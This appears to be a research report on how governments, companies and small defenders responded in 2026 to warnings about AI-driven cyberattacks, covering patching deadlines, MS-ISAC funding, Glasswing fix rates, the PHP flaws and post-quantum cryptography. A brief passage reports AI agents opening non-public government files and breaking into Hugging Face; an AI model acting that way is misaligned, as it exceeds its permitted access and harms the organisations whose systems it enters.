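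By 12 November, the task force was offering incentives to share information. Its vice chair, Emil Michael, described progress on national standards for developers' incident reports, CNA reported. Officials also recommended that agencies limit legal liability for cyber incidents for 12 months, and perhaps longer, according to Shorouk News (2026), an Egyptian newspaper relaying a Bloomberg report. They thought existing policies might discourage companies from sharing important information.

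Limiting liability could lead developers to share reports that their lawyers would otherwise hold back. But if developers get the same protection whether they report after three days or 84, they have little reason to hurry. The task force could offer protection only to developers that notify the affected organisation within a few days, and let them send the full analysis later.

Geller noted in October that CISA was not on the task force. This was odd, because the task force's job includes coordinating the government's work with critical infrastructure, and hospitals and utilities already send reports to CISA. Shorouk News names officials from the Pentagon, the Commerce Department, the Federal Trade Commission and the White House at the November meeting, but nobody from CISA. The national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, attended and could pass on what CISA knows, but by early December there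 was still no public sign that the agency had joined the task force.

CAISI, the government's testing centre, had by now become CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. On 8 November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that officials at the centre, an independent division of the Commerce Department, had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Senior officials could then learn of a worrying result sooner, but hospitals and foreign governments might trust the centre's findings less if they suspect that the White House influences what it publishes.

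On 3 December, the task force met six companies that had signed the White House's voluntary AI accord. The companies agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum internal controls in place by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The article gives no date for the incident-reporting standards the task force had discussed three weeks earlier.

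## 2025 to 2026: defenders outside the information-sharing groups

Many defenders don't belong to a sector information-sharing centre, don't employ a security specialist and have never spoken to an AI developer. They include rural hospitals, small water and power utilities, community banks, schools and town governments. Many volunteers who maintain widely used software and most organisations in poorer countries are in the same position.

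Four barriers can keep a capability warning from helping such a defender:

- The warning never arrives. A water utility with three employees may be on nobody's mailing list.
- Nobody there can interpret it. A school's technician may read that a model completed a 32-step attack and not know which of the school's computers are in danger.
- The defender can't afford to act. A town may know that someone should watch its network at night but have no money to pay them.
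- Nobody can patch the equipment, perhaps because the maker of a hospital's scanner has gone out of business.

Many small defenders face all four barriers, so a programme that removes only one may leave them no safer.

### MS-ISAC loses its federal funding

For about 20 years, American towns, schools and public hospitals could get free threat warnings from MS-ISAC, the sector centre for state and local governments. Route Fifty's *‘It's not over’* (2026) reports that federal money had supported it since 2005. Members also got help with incidents and support from a security operations centre, where analysts watch for attacks.

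In 2025 CISA ended a $10 million partnership with the Center for Internet Security (CIS), the non-profit that runs MS-ISAC. CIS then spent more than $1 million a month of its own money to keep the services going, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *US Cuts Federal Funding for MS-ISAC Cybersecurity Program*. The remaining federal funding ended on 30 September, about six months before Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, and CIS replaced free membership with fees.

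Cybersecurity Dive counted the members eight months later.

| Members of MS-ISAC | When federal funding ended | Eight months later |
|---|---|---|
| States and territories | 56 (all of them) | 23 |
| All organisations | 18,574 | 5,618 |

The second total includes 2,895 local organisations covered by memberships their states pay for, so only about 2,700 had their own. The United States has about 90,000 local governments, including school and water districts. MS-ISAC reached at most one in five of them before the cut and about one in 16 afterwards. The true shares are lower because its members also include police departments and library systems that are not separate governments.

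The lowest fee is $1,495 a year, for members with budgets under $25 million, according to Cybersecurity Dive. That is small compared with the cost of preparing for an attack, but many states had already passed their budgets when CIS introduced the fees, and some towns could not afford them. CIS gives free or cheaper membership to 254 of the 1,592 members in this group, about 16%.

A state can pay for MS-ISAC membership for all its towns, so that they don't each have to decide whether to buy it. Eleven states had committed to this by February 2026, according to StateTech's *States Step Up as MS-ISAC Moves to Paid Model* (2026), and 15 were doing so by the later count. When Washington State left because of a budget deficit, nearly 500 local organisations lost their coverage. Kentucky left after it reviewed its own security programmes and concluded that membership "did not represent an effective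 return on investment".

MS-ISAC's warnings may be as good as before. The Center for Internet Security, which operates MS-ISAC, claims in *Impact of Federal Funding Cuts to the Value of MS-ISAC CTI* that automation made up for the loss of staff. But organisations that leave no longer get MS-ISAC's ransomware alerts, lists of signs that a network has been attacked, or advice on what to do. They may also find it harder to get affordable cyber insurance, because insurers consider membership of a sector centre.

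Route Fifty's *Federal funding runs out for cyber info-sharing center* (2025) quotes the federal argument for the change, which was that every community would have "direct access to the resources and expertise" it needed. A CISA employee told Cybersecurity Dive anonymously that the agency had "nothing new" planned soon to replace the free services and was directing local governments to a federal grant programme. CISA's chief external affairs officer replied that the agency regularly gives local governments threat intelligence and free tools. Senator Mark Warner has drafted a bill to restore the funding.

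### Free tools, credits and training

CISA has a free service that scans an organisation's internet-facing systems for known vulnerabilities and reports any it finds. For a small hospital, a list of its own flaws is easier to understand than a general warning about AI. But the hospital must first hear of the service and sign up, and then someone has to fix the flaws. An external scan also doesn't cover most of what an intruder could reach once inside the network.

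The executive order of June 2026 told the Department of Homeland Security, through CISA, to make it easier for rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities to get security tools, according to *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues. These tools can include the most capable AI models. The order also told the White House budget office to look for grant money for applicants that develop AI systems to detect vulnerabilities, so the grants would not help a hospital replace a scanner. There seems to be no public count of the hospitals, banks or utilities that have received anything under these provisions.

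OpenAI had planned since April to offer its cyber models to hospitals, school districts and water utilities, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI To Extend Cyber Program to Government Agencies*. The $1 billion subsidy, which followed about four months later, is credit toward OpenAI's own products, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI is putting $1 billion behind Daybreak* (2026). A water utility can use it to check its settings or draft a repair, but not to pay a technician.

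Before that, OpenAI had offered up to $1 million in credits, model access and technical help to states and utilities after attacks on American water systems. OpenAI says the teams that used this help found and repaired flaws without interrupting the water supply, but it does not say how many utilities were involved. It reports that utilities from 40 states and the District of Columbia attended a meeting in September, and that these utilities together serve more than half the US population. A few large utilities can serve that many people, so the figure gives little indication of how many small ones attended.

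OpenAI has not disclosed how many people are taking part in its training pilot with MS-ISAC. Many of the towns that could have joined the pilot later are no longer MS-ISAC members.

Volunteers can provide some of the labour that credits do not cover. DEF CON Franklin sends security specialists to small water utilities, and began with only a handful. A volunteer can look at the equipment and tell the operator which cable to unplug. But this takes time at each site, and the utility needs someone to maintain the changes after the volunteer leaves.

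| Programme | Barrier it mainly addresses | What a small defender may still lack |
|---|---|---|
| MS-ISAC membership | Receiving and interpreting warnings | Money for repairs |
| CISA's free scanning | Interpretation, by listing specific flaws | Staff to fix them |
| Executive order of June 2026 | The cost of tools | Staff to use them |
| OpenAI's subsidy | The cost of tools | Wages and new equipment |
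| OpenAI's pilot with MS-ISAC | Interpretation, through training | A place in the pilot |
| Volunteer schemes | Interpretation, and some of the labour | Help that lasts |

None of these programmes does much about equipment that nobody can patch, beyond advice on how to isolate it.

They also help few organisations in poorer countries. OpenAI intended to extend its subsidy to "partner countries" within weeks of September. The foreign users named in its *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* are NATO, the EU's cyber agency, the French, German and Polish agencies, and Ukraine's digital ministry. A clinic in a country with no such partnership and a weak cyber agency may depend on the same public announcements that attackers read.

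OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, a set of proposals for governments published on 21 October 2026, recommends giving defenders advanced AI and dealing with insecure software, weak access controls and underfunded maintenance and recovery. Paying for maintenance and recovery would address a barrier that model credits leave in place. But the company also wants governments to require AI developers, the businesses that run or offer their models, and users to secure the systems they control. If that duty covered a small hospital that uses AI, the hospital would need money to comply. These were proposals, so there is no uptake to measure yet.

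### More flaws than volunteers can fix

Open-source maintainers have a different problem from hospitals. They receive plenty of warnings, often about specific lines of their own code, but have too little time to check and fix the flaws AI finds.

Patch the Planet, a project of OpenAI and the security company Trail of Bits, gives an idea of the backlog. Exame's *OpenAI acelera busca por falhas, mas correções viram gargalo da defesa* (2026) took these figures from its public dashboard on 25 October:

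| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Findings, in 68 open-source projects | 1,995 |
| Findings still waiting for a patch | 1,316 |
| Patches written | 679 |
| Patches that maintainers had accepted | 466 |

Maintainers had accepted patches for less than a quarter of the findings and had not yet accepted another 213 patches. Not every finding is a serious vulnerability, and an accepted patch protects users only after they install it.

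The average was about 29 findings per project. A volunteer who needs three hours to check each one and has five hours a week to spare would take about four months to check them all, before making any repairs. That is as long as the lower estimate of the open-weight lag, so attackers could have a comparable model by the time the volunteer finished checking.

Better models will not necessarily shorten this work. According to OpenAI, when two EU cyber bodies reviewed 27 software projects, maintainers confirmed 95% of the 88 AI-found issues they assessed, a much higher rate than in curl's Mythos report. But maintainers still have to repair a real flaw after confirming it, whereas they can close a false report once they have disproved it.

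Patch the Planet tries to reduce the load on maintainers by having specialists reproduce each problem, remove duplicates and test a fix before maintainers see it. Maintainers still have good reason to check the fixes. Trail of Bits examined more than 130 changes that projects had already accepted and found 21 regressions, where a change had broken something else. Sixteen affected how the software worked, four affected building or testing it, and one made it slower. None broke a security protection, but the company was assessing its own work.

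If the people who find flaws slow down to match what volunteers can handle, attackers may find the same flaws in the meantime. This nearly happened with PHP, the language behind a large share of websites. In August 2026, researchers at the companies Calif and Wiz used AI to find dangerous flaws in PHP code that dated from 2012 or earlier. Lupa.cz's *PHP2Shell očima CTO Webglobe* relays a report that three teams found the flaws independently within about five weeks.

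If three teams can find a flaw that quickly, a maintainer cannot count on it staying secret for long. Paying maintainers for their time would therefore probably help more than another round of scanning, but most of what Anthropic offered in April was credit for using its own model.

### Protection without a warning

Small defenders may not need to receive a warning if their suppliers can act on it for them. A cloud company can fix the computers that a school rents, and a payment network can block a suspicious transfer before a community bank notices it. OpenAI's list of signatories to the August open letter includes FIS and Fiserv, which run systems for many small banks and so could protect many of them at once.

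The PHP flaws tested this approach. They could let an attacker run commands on a website without a password. The PHP project released fixes on 21 October, and the French web host OVHcloud installed them for its customers. According to OVHcloud's *php2shell*, this protected more than 6 million websites on 5,000 servers without their owners having to do anything. OVHcloud's engineers also wrote fixes for eight old versions of PHP that the project no longer maintains. A supplier can therefore sometimes repair software that its customers could not patch themselves.

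Speed mattered because attackers were already trying to break in. Amazon later found an attempted attack from 17 October, four days before the fixes were released, and a confirmed break-in on 24 October, on a decoy computer set up to attract attackers. Webglobe, a smaller host with 1,200 servers, updated the supported versions of PHP in about three hours and the oldest versions by the end of the next day. A hospital that ran its own website and needed two weeks to install the fix would have finished on 4 November, 11 days after that break-in.

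Suppliers need early notice to work this fast. Help Net Security's *AI-found bugs are expected to rise* (2026) describes a five-stage plan that OpenAI drew up after the PHP response:

1. Maintainers, researchers and technical partners confirm the flaw and test a fix, partly by having AI models look for ways around it.
2. Affected organisations, such as software distributors and hosting companies, get a head start.
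3. Governments join the response.
4. Maintainers tell more distributors, service providers and operators.
5. After the release, the responders publish guidance and help operators install the fix.

Maintainers decide which organisations to warn early, based on how many others each one protects, how long it needs to prepare and whether it can keep a secret. A small clinic would seldom qualify, but its web host might. If the clinic relies on its host, its margin depends on the host's lead time and preparation time.

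Early notice also carries a risk. In the PHP case, a public announcement a few days before the fixes gave no technical details, but OVHcloud soon saw scanners searching the web for vulnerable servers. The details leaked on 20 October, and the PHP team had to bring its release forward.

Relying on suppliers also leaves gaps. Hosting.com updated its shared and managed servers, but customers who ran their own servers had to fix them themselves, according to its post *php2shell PHP Flaw*. Defenders also have to update the equipment on their own premises. Poland's cyber agency used AI to help find six flaws in MikroTik's router software, and the company released fixes. A small internet provider in a poorer country can get those fixes without belonging to any information-sharing group, but it has to learn about them and install them.

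Relying on suppliers also concentrates risk. A host keeps many websites on each server, so one flaw can expose all of them, and a host that installs fixes slowly leaves all its customers exposed. A town can ask its host how quickly it installed the PHP fixes, but may not have the expertise to judge the answer. A web host also cannot fix a badly configured login on a hospital's own network, or keep the hospital's wards running when the computers fail.

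OpenAI has suggested going further by constantly scanning the whole internet and either alerting the owners of vulnerable websites or repairing the sites automatically. It also asked whether operators who have lost administrative access to their own systems should use a vulnerability to get in and patch them. Automatic repair could help a school that has forgotten an old server exists. But Trail of Bits found regressions even in patches that engineers had checked, and an unexpected change to a hospital's systems could interrupt treatment. Alerting the hospital seems safer if it has someone who can test the repair first.

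## 2026: what defenders changed after the warnings

On 10 June 2026, CISA, the US cyber agency, gave federal agencies three days to deal with the most dangerous software flaws, partly because of AI. This was among the firmest responses to that spring's cyber warnings, but a deadline does not prove that anyone's computers are safer. At a hospital, evidence that a warning changed something could take four forms, from weakest to strongest:

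- a statement, such as the board saying that it takes AI seriously
- a new rule, such as a three-day deadline for urgent fixes
- money or staff, such as a second technician
- measurably safer systems, such as a drop from 40 days to five in the typical time to install an urgent fix

### The three-day deadline

Federal deadlines had previously averaged two to three weeks, according to Federal News Network's *AI directive focuses patching efforts on ‘highest risk’ vulnerabilities* (2026). The new deadlines depend on four questions:

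- Can outsiders reach the system over the internet?
- Is the flaw in CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalog, its public list of flaws that attackers have already used?
- Can an attacker automate every step of the attack?
- Would the attacker gain total control of the system, or only partial control?

A flaw that meets all four conditions has a three-day deadline, though press accounts differ on whether three conditions are enough. Other deadlines run up to 60 days, and the least urgent flaws can wait for the system's next major upgrade, according to Inside Privacy. IANS Research's *Prep for CISA’s New Patch Requirements and Timelines* (2026) notes that weekends count toward the deadlines and that most mature companies allow themselves more time. Satter (2026) reports in *US shortens cyber fix window to three days as AI threats rise* that agencies don't always need a patch and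 can instead disable the system or take it off the internet.

At one agency that CISA studied, only 1% of flaws needed fixing within three days, and more than 60% could wait for the next upgrade. Chris Butera, a senior CISA official, therefore hoped the directive would not create extra work.

For the most urgent flaws, defenders must also check for intruders, because a patch does not remove someone who is already inside. CISA advises agencies to decide within two hours of a flaw being listed whether it needs this treatment, to save evidence and patch within 24 hours, and to finish a report within 72 hours. A clinic with one technician could hardly meet that schedule.

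AI was only one reason for the change. CISA (2026) warned that AI might leave defenders less time between the release of a patch and the first attacks. The agency issued the directive eight days after the executive order that led to Gold Eagle, and said the directive reflected the order's priorities. But the directive also replaced two older ones, according to ExecutiveGov's *CISA Orders Federal Civilian Agencies to Prioritize Vulnerability Patching by Risk*. CISA had also occasionally set deadlines as short as one day in the past.

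The directive binds only federal civilian agencies, but it may also affect other defenders through their suppliers. FedRAMP (2026), the programme that approves cloud services for government use, told providers to adopt matching rules by 7 December. A hospital that rents the same cloud service as an agency could then get fixes sooner without doing anything.

### Did agencies comply?

Agencies had 180 days, until 7 December, to meet the new timelines. If attackers gained an open-weight equivalent of Claude Mythos Preview around 7 September, as Anthropic's researchers think, an agency that took the full 180 days would have met the timelines about 91 days after that.

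CISA was already setting three-day deadlines in September. It listed a flaw in Cisco's identity-management software on 16 September and gave agencies until 19 September to fix exposed systems, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Flags Actively Exploited Cisco ISE Flaw With No Workaround*. It also set a three-day deadline for the PHP flaws that researchers had found with AI. MeriTalk's *CISA Sets Oct. 29 Deadline for Federal Agencies* reports that CISA listed them on 26 October.

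However, the three days start when CISA lists a flaw, and the PHP fixes had been available since 21 October. CISA had urged everyone to install them that day, but an agency that waited for the binding deadline could finish as late as eight days after the fixes came out and five days after the break-in that Amazon found on one of its decoy computers.

An earlier directive gives some reason to doubt that agencies will comply. It required them to protect their cloud accounts by 20 June 2025, and 88 of 102 missed the deadline, according to ExecutiveGov's *DHS OIG Says CISA Cannot Enforce SCuBA Requirements*. The inspector general who counted them found that CISA has no legal power to enforce its directives. CISA had held more than 80 outreach sessions and reported agencies' compliance to the White House budget office. Installing patches is a different job from reconfiguring cloud accounts, so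 agencies may not miss patching deadlines at the same rate. Still, Tod Beardsley, who used to run CISA's KEV section, was "dubious" that more than a hundred agencies could meet a three-day deadline.

### Patching times and attack times

Verizon's annual report on data breaches, which CISA officials cited in support of the directive, shows how quickly organisations patched flaws before the spring warnings. According to CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way*, organisations fully fixed only 26% of the flaws in the KEV catalog in 2025, down from 38% the year before. The median time to fix one completely was 43 days. Verizon sells security services, so it benefits when customers worry about slow patching, but its figures are still a useful baseline. If the warnings worked, the 2026 figures should show a higher share fixed and a shorter median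 time.

Attackers were often faster. Mandiant found that exploitation began an average of seven days before a fix came out. If the 43-day median starts when the fix comes out, a typical organisation would be exposed for about 50 days in total. This is a rough estimate, because it adds an average to a median from a different dataset.

The PHP flaws are an example of a fast attack after the warnings. The security company Cloudflare saw thousands of attempts to exploit them in the hours before the public announcement and hundreds of thousands within two hours after it, according to ITPro's *CISA urges federal agencies to patch after PHP exploits observed*. Some may have been harmless scans by researchers, and Cloudflare sells protection against such attacks. CrowdStrike, another security company, had seen no successful attack by 23 October. It explained that attackers had to adapt the method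 to each website's PHP version and other software.

| Who installs the PHP fixes | When they finish |
|---|---|
| Webglobe, for supported versions | About three hours after it starts |
| An organisation that takes three days from the release | 24 October, the day of Amazon's confirmed break-in |
| An agency that waits for CISA's deadline | 29 October |
| An organisation that takes 2025's median of 43 days | 3 December |

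### How many of the flaws found by Mythos were fixed?

Project Glasswing was supposed to get flaws repaired before attackers had a model like Mythos Preview. According to Mostly Serious, Anthropic reported in April that maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the flaws Mythos Preview had found. Later counts cover only open-source software. The figures for 22 May come from Anthropic's update and from *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), which reproduces that day's totals. The November figures come from the dashboard itself (Anthropic, 2026) and include flaws found by other Claude models.

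| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Patched, as a share of those reported | 6% | 12% |
| Patched, as a share of those found | 0.4% | 1.7% |

The share of reported flaws with a patch doubled, but the backlog grew. In the 164 days between the two counts, Anthropic reported about 21 flaws a day and maintainers patched about three. At that rate, maintainers would need almost four years to patch the 4,458 flaws that remain, even if Anthropic reported no more.

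In June, Schneier called it "weird" that almost none of the flaws had a patch and suspected a problem with the data. Anthropic had said in May that most maintainers were still within the 90 days they normally get before a flaw becomes public, that some patches were hard to detect, and that many maintainers were overloaded. Some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down.

The 90-day period explains only part of the shortfall. By 20 August, it had ended for all 1,596 flaws reported by 22 May. Anthropic's dashboard showed 421 patches in early September. Even if all of them were for those flaws, maintainers had patched only 26%. The overload probably explains more of the shortfall.

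Companies that could assign paid engineers to fixing flaws moved faster than volunteer projects. Anthropic reported that one Palo Alto Networks release contained more than five times as many patches as usual, and that Oracle was finding and fixing flaws several times faster than before. Anthropic's business customers also used another of its models, Claude Opus 4.7, to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, mostly in their own code. These figures come from a company that sells the tools, but the gap between these companies and volunteer projects is large. A hospital may therefore get fixes for its commercial firewall sooner than for the open-source program inside its scanner.

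### Disputed totals

Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, which sells information about vulnerabilities, gives a much lower total. His *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts only 217 findings marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger on 2 November, against 629 on Anthropic's dashboard. The same gap existed in September, when he found 202 in the ledger and could not reconcile the two numbers (*The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, 2026). On either count, maintainers had patched less than an eighth of the findings Anthropic had reported to them.

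Garrity compared the 217 fixes with all 37,966 findings, which makes the result look worse than it is. Most of those findings were unconfirmed suggestions from a model, and no maintainer had yet seen them. He also thought a rise in duplicates from two to more than 1,600 showed that other people were finding the flaws first. But Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate in the ledger as a repeat of one of the company's own findings. A flaw someone else had already found would normally count as withdrawn, and there were 419 withdrawals for all reasons.

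Outside security firms confirmed 94.2% of the findings they reviewed, but Anthropic sent 3,225 of its 5,087 reports directly to maintainers without that check. The maintainers of curl rejected 19 of 34 such reports as not being vulnerabilities, rated six as low severity, and had nine left to assess. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) also covers the dispute. Of the findings that both Claude and maintainers had rated by September, Claude rated 91.5% as serious, compared with 51.3% for maintainers. Some unpatched reports may therefore not need a patch, so the fix rate understates how much work maintainers did.

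By November, VulnCheck knew of attacks using two of the 442 flaws it credited Anthropic with finding. One let outsiders read the database of Ghost, a program for running websites, without logging in. VulnCheck took the low number as evidence that the danger was exaggerated. The number could also be low because patches arrived in time or because some attacks went unnoticed.

### Staff, money and plans

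US government security chiefs also changed some of their plans. In October Michael Duffy, the acting federal chief information security officer, announced a working group on governing AI in security and said agencies no longer had the "luxury of time" to react after an attack, according to MeriTalk. His council was testing how quickly agencies could deal with devices at the edge of their networks, such as routers, that no longer receive updates. ExecutiveGov's *Acting Federal CISO Michael Duffy Sets 4 Cyber Priorities* (2026) reports that the council scheduled an exercise on AI-enabled attacks for early November. The working group is little more than an announcement so far, but replacing the old devices could make agencies measurably safer.

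Four financial regulators described their own preparations to a House committee on 1 December. Jonathan Gould, head of the OCC, had recently hired a new chief information security officer and a chief technology officer. He said the agency was critically examining its public-facing portals. John Crews, chairman of the National Credit Union Administration, pointed to a 2027 budget proposal with "additional substantial investment in cybersecurity". The heads of the FDIC and of the Federal Reserve's bank supervision said mainly that they were watching the threat closely.

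The OCC's hires are the strongest evidence of change in this testimony, because the agency has committed staff, while Crews's funding was only proposed. But FedScoop does not report that Gould made the hires because of a warning about AI. A bank would need figures, such as how long its regulator takes to fix an exposed flaw, to know whether the regulator had become harder to attack.

Some of the new money came from Anthropic, the developer that had given the warning. In August, its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced a $35 million fund for open-source security, almost nine times the $4 million the company had donated to open-source security organisations in April. The fund could address the shortage of people to write patches if maintainers can spend the money on wages.

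### The breaches of late 2026

The hearing came a week after FinCEN took some systems offline because of an intruder. The CIA and FBI had also suffered recent breaches. Maxine Waters, the committee's senior Democrat, used the FinCEN breach to question whether regulators took cyber threats seriously. FedScoop mentions the three breaches alongside the growth of AI-powered attacks but does not say that AI played a part in any of them, so they are poor evidence that the AI warnings were right or that agencies ignored them.

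AI had a clearer role in two incidents earlier in the year. An OpenAI agent opened non-public files on an Australian government portal in June, and OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July. Both incidents involved a developer's own AI systems, whereas the spring warnings were mainly about criminals and hostile states. Researchers used AI to find the flaws behind the PHP attacks, but neither MeriTalk nor ITPro attributes the attacks themselves to AI.

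A break-in by an AI agent can look to the victim like one by a person with a stolen password, so investigators may never establish whether AI was involved.

### Warnings, changes and attacks

Two of the notices below are capability warnings, and the other two concern particular flaws.

| Warning | Date in 2026 | First documented change | First documented attack of the kind warned of |
|---|---|---|---|
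| Anthropic announces Mythos Preview | 7 April | 29 April: NHS England tells staff to hide its source code. 10 June: CISA sets the three-day deadline | Autumn 2025: Anthropic reports a spying campaign that AI ran almost entirely by itself |
| The NCSC predicts a surge of urgent updates as AI finds more flaws | 1 May | 10 June: NHS England tells hospital boards to check that they have deadlines for repairs | By 17 October: someone tries to exploit the PHP flaws |
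| CISA lists the Cisco flaw | 16 September | 19 September: deadline for federal agencies | Before 16 September |
| The PHP project releases its fixes | 21 October | Within hours of starting: Webglobe updates supported versions | 17 October: the same attempt |

Defenders responded much faster to the notices about flaws than to the capability warnings, probably because the notices specified what to install. The first rule changes came three to six weeks after those warnings. Attackers had often acted before a warning came out, as with the deepfake frauds that financial regulators warned about.

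The attack dates depend on what counts as the same kind of attack. The 2025 spying campaign used an older Claude model, so under a stricter definition the first attack might be the Hugging Face break-in in July 2026. It is also uncertain when defenders made changes. For example, a bank may have sped up its patching in April without telling anyone.

Even with perfect dates, the table could not show what would have happened without the warnings. CISA might have shortened its deadlines anyway, since organisations were fixing a smaller share of known exploited flaws. NHS England's June letter did not mention AI. If a warning led a hospital to fix a flaw in time, there would be no attack to record.

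Comparing similar organisations would provide better evidence. CISA's directive binds federal agencies but not state governments, so researchers could compare how patching times changed in each. Suppose the federal median fell from 20 days to 8 while the state median fell from 40 to 34. The states' improvement would suggest that federal agencies might have improved by six days without the directive, so researchers could attribute the other six days of the federal improvement to it. This assumes that both groups would otherwise have improved by the same number of days and that states did not copy the federal rule, which some may have done.

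Measuring the effect of the warnings themselves would be harder, because anyone could read Anthropic's announcement in April. Researchers could instead compare software companies that joined Glasswing in April with similar ones that joined in June. The companies Anthropic admitted first may already have been the fastest at fixing flaws, so researchers would have to allow for that.

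## December 2026: the warning about cryptography

On 2 December 2026, the US National Security Agency (NSA) told operators of military and intelligence networks to replace their encryption sooner, partly because AI companies had made discoveries that affect cryptography in use. The NSA did not reveal what the discoveries were. Such a warning is hard for defenders to act on because replacing encryption takes years, and spies can copy encrypted data today and keep it until someone finds a way to read it.

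### What public-key cryptography protects

Public-key cryptography has two main uses. It lets two computers agree on a secret key over a network where others may be listening, as when a hospital sends a patient's records to a laboratory. It also makes digital signatures possible, which a medical scanner can use to check that a software update came from the manufacturer.

Most systems use RSA or elliptic curve cryptography. To break RSA, an attacker must find the two prime numbers whose product is a given very large number. For the common 2048-bit version, this would take many trillions of years, according to Metz's *AI has not cracked encryption yet, but it is getting closer*. A large quantum computer could do it far faster, but publicly known ones are too small and fragile. *Future of Cybersecurity* (2024), from the US government's audit office (GAO), reported that some experts predicted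 a capable machine might exist in 10 to 20 years.

Post-quantum algorithms run on ordinary computers but rely on mathematical problems that should be hard even for a quantum computer. NIST published standards for them in 2024, including ML-KEM for agreeing on keys and ML-DSA for signatures. Both use lattices, which are repeating grids of points in hundreds or thousands of dimensions.

### Why replacing it takes years

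A hospital has cryptography in its browsers, remote logins, backup software, scanners and door locks, and suppliers chose most of it. Shiu (2025) warned in *NCSC publishes new post-quantum guidance* that even finding it all takes some work. Working out which systems need changing, and which are urgent, then takes specialised skills that a good security expert may not have. Shiu's company sells help with this work. Devices are harder still to fix, because some check their own software with a key built into the hardware, and the hospital may have to replace them.

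Earlier changes were slow too. Qryptonic (2025), another company selling such services, cites NIST's finding that the move from one encryption standard, Triple DES, to its successor took 23 years. NIST expects the post-quantum change to be much larger because every public-key algorithm must be replaced.

NSA (2022) first notified operators of national security systems in September 2022. They could install little at first because the agency advised them to wait for the final standards, according to Nextgov's *NSA Releases Post-Quantum Algorithms, Aims for Full Implementation by 2035* (2022). The NSA wanted routers and similar equipment converted by 2030, and browsers, servers and cloud services by 2033, according to OODA Loop's *NSA sets 2035 post quantum cryptography deadline*. President Trump set dates for federal agencies in Executive Order 14412 in June 2026. The table combines American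 and British deadlines.

| Task | Deadline | Time left on 2 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| New purchases for US national security systems | 1 January 2027 | 30 days |
| British organisations' inventory and first plan | 2028 | 1 to 2 years |
| Key agreement in the most important US federal systems | 2030 | 3 to 4 years |
| British organisations' highest-priority work | 1 January 2031 | 4 years and 1 month |
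| Signatures in the most important US federal systems | 2031 | 4 to 5 years |
| Everything else, in both countries | 2035 | 8 to 9 years |

### Rumours, then four papers

The public heard rumours first. On 17 November, cryptographers held a workshop on lattices at MIT, with a session called "Understanding the Anthropic results". A week later Scott Aaronson, a quantum computing expert at the University of Texas, wrote on his blog that he was "virtually certain" AI laboratories were holding back important results about cryptography. He had also heard that one laboratory could factor large numbers quickly, which would break RSA, but didn't know how much to believe it.

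Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic paper leaves RSA encryption intact as global cybersecurity panic intensifies* (2026) describes what followed. On 28 November, an app developer posted that he had heard a laboratory had broken 2048-bit RSA, and Elon Musk replied that he had heard the same from a few people. Aaronson's comment later appeared struck through on his blog.

On 29 November, an Anthropic engineer drew attention to the new Cryptography Incident Review Group, a group of 21 cryptographers formed to review code-breaking discoveries and advise on disclosing them. Within hours, a workshop organiser renamed the MIT session "Discussion", which made people more suspicious. Germany's cyber agency began examining the RSA claim, according to The Straits Times' *AI encryption scare ebbs, but new security fears emerge*. Ciaran Martin, formerly of Britain's NCSC, called the laboratories' silence "a clown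 show".

Anthropic ended some of the speculation on 30 November by publishing four theoretical papers on lattices, with results found using unreleased Claude models. The main paper describes a way for a quantum computer to attack the mathematics behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA. Anthropic's announcement, most of which appears in ETV Bharat's *US Tech Giants Back Government Push For Quantum-Safe Security* (2026), describes the method as "asymptotically faster" than earlier ones, which means it is faster only for very large keys.

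A made-up example shows how a faster method can be useless. Suppose the old attack takes 2<sup>n</sup> steps for a key of size n, and the new one takes 2<sup>n/2 + 1000</sup>. The new attack is faster for any key larger than 2,000. But at a size of 200, the old attack takes 2<sup>200</sup> steps and the new one takes 2<sup>1100</sup>.

Vadim Lyubashevsky, an IBM cryptographer in the review group, told ITPro that even 2<sup>1000</sup> quantum operations (about 10<sup>301</sup>) would fall well short of what the attack needs against the weakest versions of the two standards. For comparison, the observable universe contains roughly 10<sup>80</sup> atoms.

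The result still lowered Anthropic's long-term confidence in structured lattices, the more regular kind that both standards use, while the other three papers raised its confidence in unstructured ones. The review group expected others to improve the attack soon, according to iTnews' *Anthropic says mathematical find raises questions about some forms of post-quantum encryption*. The group still advised organisations to keep switching from the older systems, because a quantum computer could break those with far less effort. It also recommended the highest security level each application can support and hybrid systems that combine algorithms based on different mathematics.

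This part of the disclosure went fairly well. Anthropic showed drafts to the government and outside cryptographers, then published papers that anyone could check, along with advice from experts. The NCSC told organisations to keep to its existing timetable, according to ITPro's *Anthropic research does not threaten post-quantum cryptography, says NCSC*.

### The announcements of 2 December

Two days later the NSA published its advisory. The same day, it issued a calmer joint statement with CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House's cyber office. In *Feds*, Matishak and Martin (2026) quote the agencies as confirming "recent discoveries that impact the security of some cryptographic systems currently in use".

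That night Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle urged organisations to adopt NIST's post-quantum standards "as soon as possible". Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026) and OpenAI's statement of the same title share the same two-sentence text, which gives no reason for the urgency.

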